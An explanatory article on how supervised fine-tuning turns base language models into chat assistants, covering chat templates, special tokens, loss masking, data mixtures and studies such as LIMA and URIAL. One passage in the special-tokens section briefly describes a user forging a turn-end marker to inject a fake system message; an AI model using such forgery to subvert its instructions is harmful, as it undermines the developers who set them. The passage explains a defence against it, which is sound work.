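# Supervised fine-tuning of base language models into chat assistants: what the training teaches about roles and chat contexts

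## What a base model does with a conversation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers take a model that has learned to continue any kind of text and train it further on example outputs they have chosen. When the examples are conversations between a user and an assistant, the resulting model answers as the assistant and stops when its answer is complete. The model could already produce some of this behaviour before fine-tuning.

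### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Models learn to assign these probabilities during pre-training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes as training to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations. A base model is a model that has had only this training.

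For a document with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, pre-training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the sum

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the penalty for one prediction. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Nothing in the sum records who wrote a token, whether it is true, or whether it answers an earlier question. These things matter only as far as they help prediction, which they often do. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding how to multiply.

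A base model may continue a user's request instead of answering it. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example about GPT-3, the company's base model of 2020. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, GPT-3 might follow the request "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old", and then a similar request about the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, because a bare request with no reply beneath it could easily come from a list of exercises, where the next line is another exercise. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as though the text were on a random webpage. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, responded to the same request with a simple sentence about people who went to the Moon and took pictures.

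Base models differ in how often they answer a question put to them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compares how often several openly available base models do so with and without a template (fixed text placed around the question). Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every question. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one, so the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model". One likely reason for these differences is that some pre-training data already contain chat-like text.

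### Prompting a base model into dialogue

A user can get an answer from a base model by giving it a document in which an answer is likely to come next. For example, the user can put the label "Human:" before the question and the label "Assistant:" on the line below, with nothing after it. The text now looks like a transcript, in which a speaker's label is usually followed by that speaker's reply, so the likely continuation shifts from another question to an answer. Marks and colleagues call this conditioning, in the probability theory sense. The model itself is unchanged and still predicts text, but the layout makes a helpful reply the most probable text.

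Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, took this first step towards a general chat assistant at Anthropic. Their prompt was about 4,600 words long and consisted of fourteen invented conversations, which two of the researchers wrote ad hoc before the team had any tests to measure the results. jareddk posted the full text on GitHub as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It introduces "a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant" and lists the assistant's qualities, including politeness, honesty and a dislike of misleading people. The conversations follow, separated by rows of dashes. One person asks whether salt matters when cooking spaghetti, another wants a physics abstract explained, and a third has had tingling in one hand for three weeks. A real user's message goes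 after the last conversation, under the same label as the invented users' messages, and the model continues from "Assistant:".

The prompt affected the models' behaviour as well as the layout of their text. None of its conversations shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, yet Askell and colleagues observed that the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, as the polite and careful character in the text presumably would. A version of the prompt with only one sample conversation seemed to do worse when contractors compared the models. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, better.

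A much shorter version of the technique is still in use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from a base model without SFT. Its prompt has no sample conversations. It begins with a few sentences describing a conversation between a user and an assistant that thinks before it answers, followed by the user's question and the label "Assistant:".

### Why the model writes the human's next line

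After writing the assistant's answer, a base model often goes on to write the human's reply as well. Askell and colleagues ran into this when they measured the toxicity of their models' output. When asked to complete a sentence, the models did so and then tended to add a satisfied reply from the human, typically "Thanks! This looks great!" These pleasantries lowered the toxicity scores by more than the prompt itself did. To get a usable measurement, the researchers had to block the models from producing the label "Human:".

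Next-token prediction easily explains this. The document is a dialogue between two speakers, and in thirteen of the fourteen sample conversations the human speaks again after the assistant's first answer. Marks and colleagues liken a base model to an author who must keep track of several characters. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and a good continuation depends on what each of them believes and wants. The model is not Linda or David, just as it is not the human or the assistant in a transcript, and nothing in pre-training marks one speaker's lines as the model's own.

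Askell and colleagues also used this habit in their chat interface, where the literal string "Human:" signaled that a response was complete. The assistant's turn therefore ended when the model began to write the human's turn. This worked only while the model kept to the layout. The researchers left completely unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models "would be very unlikely to keep to the format of the dialogue" or to produce the stop signal.

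### From a prompt to changed parameters

A long prompt takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and can waste computing power each time the model runs. Askell and colleagues show that fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text, which would avoid both problems, has a different effect from prompting. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not give 64 a high probability straight away, though it picks up the counting quickly once a sequence is under way. In their notation, prompting with $C$ gives $P(X \mid C)$, the probability of a text $X$ given $C$, while fine-tuning on $C$ shifts the model's general distribution over texts, $P(X)$, towards texts like $C$.

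They proposed a middle course, context distillation. It trains a model that does not have the prompt to match the predictions of the original model that does:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the new one, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first. The loss is zero when the new model behaves as if the prompt were always there. In practice the distilled model came close, with contractors preferring the prompted model in about 53% of comparisons. SFT uses a simpler target, the text of example replies. It usually trains on thousands of them, so that the assistant's way of responding no longer depends on sample conversations in the prompt.

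### The stages of post-training

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. SFT usually comes first, followed by training on preferences and reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this sequence standard with InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the SFT model responded to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly.

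The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples, the figure fell to 71%, so good prompting closed only a part of the gap. OpenAI suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and noted that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training. The small scale of the training is only indirect evidence of where the abilities came from.

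Developers have since added steps to the sequence and rearranged it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes using fixed rules instead of a model of human preferences to compute rewards, such as checking the final answer to a maths problem or running tests on a program. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from such rewards alone. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek therefore put SFT back at the start, using a curated set of long worked solutions, and then alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning.

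Most released chat models have been through several of these stages, so their behavior cannot be attributed to SFT alone. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT to the SFT baseline about 73% of the time, so the later training changed the responses enough for people to notice. A model's name does not reliably show which training it received, since OpenAI had also used the name InstructGPT for earlier models that learned only from demonstrations. It is just as easy to credit SFT with something the base model could already do. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model that answers questions may owe little of that ability to fine-tuning, since its base model already answered every question in the comparison above. The cleanest evidence about SFT comes from testing the same model immediately before and after it, because a test of a finished chat model measures the combined effect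 of everything its developer did.

### What the training must settle

Training on conversations has to settle when the model should speak, when it should stop, and in whose voice it should write.

A base model has no fixed point at which the user's message ends and a reply begins, so if a message breaks off, the model may continue it. Askell and colleagues dealt with this by adding the label "Assistant:" themselves. Chat templates, the formats that separate turns in modern systems, do the same with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model has to learn what this marker means through fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* explains that the marker then leads the model to write a reply "instead of doing something unexpected like continuing the user's message".

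A language model has to predict when to stop as well as which word comes next. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, describe generation as a series of draws from the vocabulary plus one extra symbol that ends the text. They prove that this is equivalent to deciding at each step whether to stop and, if not, choosing a word. A model can learn to make that decision well only if its training text has the end symbol in the right places. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports that on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, a base model frequently gave the correct answer and then continued into irrelevant material, including the token that marks the start of a new web document in its training data. The paper attributes this to the model having learned about document boundaries without being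 rewarded for stopping at the end of an answer. The problem is stopping in the wrong place, not just excess length, since Cheng and colleagues note that base models often write shorter responses than fine-tuned ones.

When a base model writes the assistant's lines in a conversation, it is writing for a character, and it draws on whatever the text implies about that character. Askell and colleagues saw a risk in this, because an assistant in a story can book a flight, and a model that imitates one may imply that it can too. They wanted the model to be honest about its own abilities. Example conversations can teach this only if the people who write them know what those abilities are.

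## How chat transcripts become a training signal

Developers usually store an example conversation as a list of messages. Each message has text and a role, which labels the speaker. Suppose a user asks "What is 2+2?", the assistant answers "4", the user asks "And times 3?", and the assistant answers "12". The list then has four messages, two with the role "user" and two with the role "assistant". A system message, with instructions or background for the whole conversation, may come before them.

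A language model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so the chat template converts this list into one. It joins the messages in order and adds markers to show where each message begins and ends and who it is from. During training, the template formats complete conversations. When people use the finished model, the template formats the conversation so far, and the model writes the next reply.

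### From messages to tokens

In 2023 OpenAI published a note on Chat Markup Language (ChatML), the format behind its ChatGPT models. OpenAI explained that earlier GPT models had worked with unstructured text, whereas a ChatML document is a sequence of messages, each with contents and a header that names the author. Alibaba's Qwen models also use the format, and Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes it in full.

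ChatML represents the first question as a turn-start token, the word "user", a line break, the question and a turn-end token. The reply comes after another line break and has the same layout, with "assistant" in place of "user" and "4" in place of the question. The second question and its answer follow in the same format.

Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, uses more markers. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a format in which the conversation starts with a begin-of-text token and each role name appears between two header tokens.

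| | ChatML in Qwen | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | No extra token | Begin-of-text token |
| Header of a message | Turn-start token, role name, line break | Header-opening token, role name, header-closing token, two line breaks |
| End of a message | Turn-end token, then a line break | End-of-turn token, with the next header directly after it |
| End of the whole text | End-of-document token | End-of-text token |

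When the model is in use, the template ends with an assistant header that has nothing after it. For the second question in the example, the model would receive the first question, the answer "4", the second question and then this empty header. Llama 3 then generates the reply and an end-of-turn token, at which point the software stops generation. In OpenAI (2024), the application likewise always sets the role, and the model generates the content and the end of the turn.

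### Special tokens

The markers in both formats are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structure. Llama 2, Meta's previous generation, relied mainly on tags made of ordinary characters. PyTorch's tutorial *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* shows the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) splitting one of these tags into ordinary tokens for the opening bracket, the letters inside and the closing bracket. In Llama 3, every marker is a single token with its own number, such as 128009 for the end-of-turn token.

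The role names are ordinary words. According to *Breaking the Block* (2025), "user" is number 882 in the Llama vocabulary and "assistant" is 78191, while the two header tokens are 128006 and 128007. Qwen's turn-start and turn-end tokens are 151644 and 151645, just above the 151,643 entries for ordinary text. A model therefore begins fine-tuning with what it learned about the word "assistant" in pre-training, but it may have learned nothing about the marker before it.

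Reserved tokens also make it harder for a user to forge a message. If software joins everything together as plain text, a user can type the characters of a turn-end marker and then add a fake system message. OpenAI's note on ChatML compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The software can prevent this forgery by inserting the markers as tokens and encoding the user's words separately. In a Llama 2 example from PyTorch's tutorial, the typed characters of a special token become three ordinary tokens. This protects the layout of the conversation but does not by itself make the model treat the text under each label appropriately.

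Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model. If a token never appears in the training text, the model can't learn a useful embedding from that text, so the embedding may be of no use. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a paper on how to detect such tokens, notes that many models include untrained special tokens. Developers typically add them so that they can fine-tune the model later without changing its tokenizer. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, count 982 reserved placeholders in the vocabulary of Evon, their model for English and eight Indian languages. Some special tokens appear in pre-training by accident. *Fishing for Magikarp* suggests that code and guides on the web quote them as normal text, and that some tokenizers then convert the quoted characters into the real token.

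Untrained embeddings can make fine-tuning unstable. In the Llama 3 8B base model, the end-of-turn token and both header tokens have weights of zero. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a modified release of the model, warns that this might produce invalid gradients (the values used to update each parameter during training). It replaces the three tokens' weights with the mean of all the other tokens' weights. In a 2024 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Daniel Han gave the same warning about applying the Llama 3 chat model's template to the base model.

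The problem can depend on model size. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models mainly for software engineering. Their developers gave the new chat tokens random embeddings before pre-training and left them unchanged until mid-training, a stage between pre-training and SFT. The smaller model, XS.2, trained successfully, but in the larger one, M.1, the mismatch between these embeddings and the trained ones caused spikes in the gradients and left some parts of the network inactive. The developers then set each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces that spell it, so the marker that opens a block of reasoning began close to the pieces of the word "think". For the first 100 steps, they trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. Of the strategies they tried, this one gave the most stable training and the fewest formatting errors in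 tool calls.

### Tool results and reasoning

Many assistants can now call tools, such as a search engine or a weather service, and chat templates differ in where they put the results. Qwen3 puts them in user messages with special tags, so its "user" role covers more than what the human user writes. OpenAI's harmony format, made for its gpt-oss models, has a separate tool role and names the specific tool in the message header. It also separates system messages, which carry details such as the current date, from developer messages, which carry the application's instructions.

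Newer templates also separate the model's reasoning from its answer. Qwen3 puts the reasoning between a pair of tags at the start of the assistant's message. In harmony, the model writes separate messages and assigns each one to a channel. For the question "What is 2 + 2?", OpenAI's sample output has a short note in the "analysis" channel that this is simple arithmetic, followed by "2 + 2 = 4." in the "final" channel. Only the "final" message is meant for the user. OpenAI advises against showing users the analysis because the model was not trained to meet the same safety standards there as in the final message.

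A template can switch reasoning off by writing part of the assistant's message in advance. Qwen3's template adds an empty reasoning block after the assistant header, and the model goes straight to the answer (Hugging Face, *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, 2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method. Laguna's template adds only the tag that closes the reasoning. In each case the added text acts as an extension of the header, and the model has to learn from examples what kind of text follows it.

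Chat templates differ in whether they keep reasoning from earlier replies. Qwen3's template removes reasoning from before the latest real user message and keeps any written since, which lets the model follow a plan through several tool calls. OpenAI recommends much the same for its harmony format. Laguna is trained with all earlier reasoning still in view. A training example has to follow the rule of its own template, or the model will learn from conversations that look different from the ones it processes in use.

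### The loss on the assistant's tokens

SFT uses the same penalty for each token as pre-training. It adds a loss mask, which selects the penalties that count. Let $m_t$ be 1 if token $x_t$ belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 if it does not. The loss for one conversation is then

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives the loss in this form, with a mask of zero for user, system and tool tokens and for padding, the filler that makes sequences equally long. Some papers, such as *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), use the sum without dividing it. In both versions, each prediction depends on everything before it, including the user's messages, but only predictions of the assistant's tokens count toward the loss. Those tokens include the end-of-turn token that closes the reply. The loss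 normally excludes the assistant header because the template supplies it.

The worked example below uses only the first question and answer. After the question and the empty assistant header, the model has two tokens to predict, "4" and the end-of-turn token. The probabilities are invented.

| Token to predict | Probability before SFT | Penalty | Probability after SFT | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
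| "4" | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| End-of-turn token | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | | 2.90 | | 0.08 |

About four fifths of the fall comes from the end-of-turn token. The base model already assigned a fair probability to the correct answer, but almost none to this token coming next. The probability that the model writes exactly "4" and then stops is the product of the two, which rises from 0.3% to 85.5%.

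A longer reply of, say, 300 tokens still has only one end-of-turn token, which makes up a small part of the mean loss. But the same token ends every reply in the training data, while the words vary, so the model gets a lot of training on this one prediction. The model is also trained to continue, because at every earlier point in the reply the next token is something else, and any probability it puts on stopping leaves less for the correct token.

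### What the mask does

The model gets no penalty for failing to predict "What is 2+2?", which is reasonable because the user could have asked almost anything. But the question still affects the training. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each position draw on the internal representations of earlier positions. When the model predicts "4", it uses its representations of the words in the question. If the prediction is poor, the gradient passes back through attention to those representations and changes the parameters that produced them. The model thus learns to read users' messages in ways that help it reply, even though it isn't trained to write them.

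*Recurrent Looped Transformer* makes the same point about its own, less common design. The network updates its internal state as it processes user, system and tool tokens, and the gradients from the assistant's tokens flow back through those updates.

Even with the mask, an update that improves the assistant's replies can also change the model's predictions of user text, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Since the mask excludes user text from the loss, the loss does not guide that change.

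A similar gap follows each reply. The end-of-turn token after "4" is in the loss because the model has to predict it. In ChatML, the next tokens are a line break, the turn-start token and the word "user", all outside the loss. This normally has no consequences, since the software stops at the end-of-turn token. If the software let the model continue, the model would be predicting tokens at positions where SFT had never corrected it.

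The same reasoning applies to tools. *Thinking with Programming Vision* trains a model to write code that edits images. The loss covers the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, while the mask excludes the user's text and the tool's output. Including the output in the loss would train the model to make up the tool's results. The tools do not run during this training, because the results come from a stored copy of each conversation.

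Because of masking, the model processes much more text than it is trained to produce. Raj and colleagues estimate that roughly 15 billion of the 80.53 billion token positions in the SFT run behind Evon counted towards the loss. That is less than a fifth, although the total includes padding.

### Which tokens to include

When a conversation has several replies, developers can train on every assistant turn or only on the last one. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a summary of a book chapter, lists both as common choices. If each number in the example is one token, training on every turn puts four tokens in the loss: "4", "12" and the end-of-turn token after each. Training only on the last turn leaves "12" and its end-of-turn token in the loss, and "4" serves only as context. Last-turn training can be useful when an early reply is poor, because the model can learn from the recovery without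 learning to write the poor reply.

Developers who train only on the last assistant turn can still use the earlier replies by unrolling the conversation into several examples, one ending after "4" and another after "12". Because the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, these examples train the same predictions as a single pass over the full conversation with every assistant turn in the loss. Unrolling takes more computing power because the model processes the first exchange twice.

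Training on a separate sequence for each reply is worth the extra computation when the chat template changes earlier turns. Suppose the template removes old reasoning once the user has replied. The first reply must then include its reasoning when the model is learning to write it, but omit that reasoning when it is context for the second reply, so a single sequence cannot be used to train both replies.

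*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model that start from the same base model and data mix but differ in which assistant turns count toward the loss. Every assistant turn counts for the version that answers directly. For the version that reasons first, only the final turn counts, including its reasoning, and the developers unrolled each multi-turn conversation into as many as five examples.

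Developers also have to decide how much weight each reply gets. Averaging the loss over all tokens favours long replies. If the first reply has 2 tokens and the second has 198, the first gets 1% of the weight. *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) instead divides each turn's loss by the number of tokens in that turn. It reports that this makes the model significantly more accurate, especially in complex conversations with several turns. The change also gives more weight to stopping after a short answer, because the end-of-turn token is a larger part of a short turn.

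Developers can also train the model on the user's text. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi et al., 2024) argues for this and finds that it helps most when the instructions are long and the outputs short, or when there are few training examples. In those cases, the replies alone give the model little text to learn from. However, the model then also learns to write the user's side, including the user header that follows the assistant's end-of-turn token.

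More recent projects, including Mellum 2 and Evon, have generally kept the mask on user text. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue in which models play people with given biographies, compares loss on all tokens with loss on the final turn alone, and uses final-turn loss for all fine-tuned models in its main experiments. This is only indirect evidence against training on user text, because final-turn loss also leaves out the biographies and all earlier turns.

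### Common faults

The model learns the format from the examples, so a small mistake in preparing them can have a large effect. Suppose a script accidentally omits or masks the end-of-turn token. In the worked example, the loss would then include only the penalty for "4" and would fall to 0.11. Training would appear to have gone well, but the model would be no more likely to stop than before, so it would give the right answer and then keep writing.

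One way to make this mistake is to use the end-of-turn token as padding and then mask all padding, which also masks the tokens that end real turns. Developers commonly pad Qwen's sequences with its end-of-document token, which avoids the problem. Qwen's documentation describes the opposite mistake, a doubled end-of-turn token after the last turn, as "less harmful" in fine-tuning.

A model can mark the end of its reply correctly and still keep generating if the software stops only at the end-of-document token. According to Qwen's documentation, most software does not handle the end of a turn separately and checks only for a single end-of-sequence token. Qwen therefore registers its turn-end token as the end-of-sequence token.

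A mismatch between the chat templates used in training and at inference is another frequent cause of trouble. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, says an incorrect template is the most common reason that models work well in its software but produce gibberish, repeat themselves or never stop in another program. OpenAI likewise warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format. The mismatch can be hard to see. A tokenizer may add its own token to text that the template has already completed, so the AI Engineer talk recommends checking the token sequence as well as the readable prompt.

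*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* warns that a model can perform significantly worse if the chat format in deployment differs from the one in reinforcement learning by even a missing line break or an extra space. Laguna's developers re-create the conversation with the deployed template after every step of generation and check that the text matches exactly. They also traced some apparent format errors to the software that reads tool calls, which silently dropped text from correct model output when several tokens arrived together.

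### What goes into the training data

The loss works the same way for any set of transcripts, so the choice of transcripts strongly influences how the assistant behaves. Datasets have grown a great deal since InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 prompts. According to Manning's summary, a good general model usually needs around a million prompts, with diminishing returns beyond that. Yang and colleagues used about 4.4 million examples of competition mathematics for Nemotron-Cascade 2, plus 816,000 on writing and checking proofs. Other language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the responses. The loss does not depend on who wrote a reply, so a model trained on another model's replies learns to imitate how that model answers.

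Laguna shows how far a current mixture can be from everyday conversation. Its developers planned three passes of roughly 40 billion tokens each, and stopped early if test scores indicated that they should. By tokens, the data consisted of the following:

| Type of example | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks with tools, without reasoning | About 30% |
| Coding tasks with tools, with reasoning | About 45% |
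| Mathematics with tools | About 3% |
| Everything else | About 22% |

These figures are approximate, since the same document elsewhere puts work with tools at about 85% of the tokens. It sorts the data by task and does not give a share for multi-turn conversations. Ordinary back-and-forth chat belongs in the last row, so it can have made up at most about a fifth of the mixture. The developers included the data in that row to keep the model from forgetting how to do other things. Chat had a larger share in the previous stage, mid-training, where general chat, including multi-turn dialogue, took up about 30% of the training budget.

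Evon's broader mixture covers question answering, reasoning, mathematics, summarization, tool use and multi-turn dialogue. Of its examples, 64% are in English and 36% are in Indian languages. When Raj and colleagues translated examples, they left code, mathematical notation and function names unchanged so that a translated conversation would still work with the original tools.

The mixture also teaches the model what a system message is for. System messages are outside the loss, so the model learns to follow them only from replies that do so. OpenAI said in its 2023 note on ChatML that it had trained on only a few system messages, and that examples in user messages had much more effect on its models. Without specific training on system messages, Laguna broke the rules in them so often that over half of its reinforcement learning tasks received zero reward before the code was even assessed.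 Its developers therefore added extra requirements to the system messages of coding tasks and collected replies that met them.

Later training can undo what the transcripts taught. After SFT, Evon answered in English only 8.7% of the time when extracting answers from texts in Indian languages. Raj and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with rewards that did not depend on language, and the figure rose to 91.7%.

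### The assistant as a pattern of text

The model's input is one sequence of tokens, in which a certain kind of text follows a certain header and ends with a certain token. Nothing in the loss identifies the model as one of the speakers. The mask comes closest, because it separates the assistant's tokens from everyone else's, but it is not part of the input and only determines which errors change the parameters.

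The loss formula doesn't depend on which words label the roles. Developers could swap "user" and "assistant" in every header, keep the loss on the same replies, and train the model to answer questions under the label "user". The swap might make training slower, because both words already have meanings from pre-training, and the model would have to learn to answer under a label that usually belongs to the person asking.

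Developers can put statements about identity into the transcripts. For example, the recommended system message for gpt-oss begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT. Like the user's question, this statement is context, and it affects training only through the replies that follow it. If a reply in the data begins "I am an AI assistant", those words are tokens to predict, just like "4". The objective defines "assistant" only as the text that follows the assistant header, and doesn't identify the model with the assistant.

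## How much of the assistant was already in the base model

Training on chat transcripts lowers the loss on the assistant's replies, but the final loss doesn't show how close the base model already was to writing such replies. To find out, researchers have cut down the training, or replaced it with something much simpler, and tested the resulting assistant. If a little training or a simple substitute is enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant, most of what the assistant can do must come from pre-training.

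### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, their word for the training that follows, teaches the model which formats to use when interacting with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

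"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no preference or reinforcement training. Stack Exchange and wikiHow supplied 600 of the examples, a Reddit forum for short fiction supplied 150, and an existing collection of language tasks supplied 50. The researchers wrote the other 200. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses in a consistent style.

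Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated its response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test, training a smaller model on up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the scores ChatGPT gave its responses.

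LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges. The model could still refer back to earlier messages, but it failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, and failures fell to 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from nothing, so the base model must already have had much of this ability. The earlier failures show that training on single exchanges had not brought it out reliably.

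### Replacing the training with a prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared each token in a chat model's responses with the one its base model would have chosen, given the same question and the response so far. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which had both SFT and training on human preferences, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The models disagreed most about words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and mostly near the start of a response. The base model would usually have given the same facts in answer to the question. Two models trained with SFT alone also showed few large disagreements with their base models.

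The comparison helps the base model a good deal, because the base model predicts each token from what the chat model has already written. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", the text is clearly an answer, and a base model will probably continue it as one. Strong disagreement at 5% of positions also amounts to ten tokens in a 200-token response, and a single token at the start can determine whether the text becomes an answer.

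Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of a description of the assistant and three sample exchanges. It is 671 words long, about a seventh the length of the Anthropic prompt of 2021. In the first two samples, the assistant explains renewable energy and advises a detective on questioning a suspect lawfully. In the third, a user wants to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant responds with sympathy and suggests better options.

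GPT-4 scored the responses on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity for 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT scored them on safety for 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and preference training) |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
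| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and preference training) |

The style of the samples made a large difference. With plainly written sample exchanges and no description of the assistant, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a replacement for all fine-tuning, and said models may still need fine-tuning for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

### Training on replies alone

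URIAL and LIMA both give the model instructions paired with good responses. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. Ordinary SFT trains a model on $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ given an instruction $x$. Their variant, response tuning, keeps the chat format but replaces every instruction with an empty string, so the model learns only $p(y)$, or what responses look like in general, and never sees which instruction a response answers.

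They applied this to two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, using LIMA's examples with the 30 dialogues included. They measured the result with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two responses to an instruction is better, with a correction for length. They compared each resulting model with the same base model after ordinary SFT on LIMA, so a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. None of the models had preference or reinforcement training.

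Response-tuned Llama 2 won 43.3% of the comparisons against its instruction-tuned counterpart, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%. Including the instructions in training helped, since the response-tuned models lost more often than they won, but training on responses alone produced most of the improvement over the base model.

Hewitt and colleagues considered whether the responses revealed the missing instructions, since some begin by restating the request. They used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses and rewrite them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate stayed about the same, at 43.3%.

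The familiar role names may also have helped. When the researchers repeated the Llama 2 comparison with the labels "A" and "B", response tuning won 41.8% of the time. Familiar words may help a little, but a model can learn to answer under a meaningless label, as the loss formula suggests. The experiment compares two fine-tuned models with each other, so it does not measure whether meaningful labels improve both.

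### Why the base model did not answer

To explain these results, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models could already tell which reply belongs to which request. They took two instructions with their responses and checked whether the model gave the first instruction's own response a higher probability than the other one:

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

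Here $\text{response}'$ is a good reply to the other instruction. A model that ignored the instruction it was given would be right about half the time. Fine-tuning did not improve the models' ability to match replies to instructions. Base Llama 2 was right for 80.4% of pairs, and the version with ordinary SFT was right for 77.4%. OLMo was right for 74.5% before SFT and 74.3% after.

A base model can pass this test and still almost never answer, because both replies may be much less probable than other text. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model gives the recipe a probability of 0.5% and an unrelated reply 0.005% (these numbers are invented). Nearly all the rest goes to further requests and other web text. If training makes any text that looks like a reply 150 times as probable, the recipe rises to 75% and the unrelated reply to only 0.75%. The model now usually answers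 correctly, although the training taught it nothing about tiramisu or about which reply fits.

The test is fairly rough because it compares the probabilities of whole responses. These fall with every added token, so a short unrelated response can get a higher probability than a long correct one. Differences in response length may explain some of the failures in both the base models and the fine-tuned ones.

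### Training on a single task

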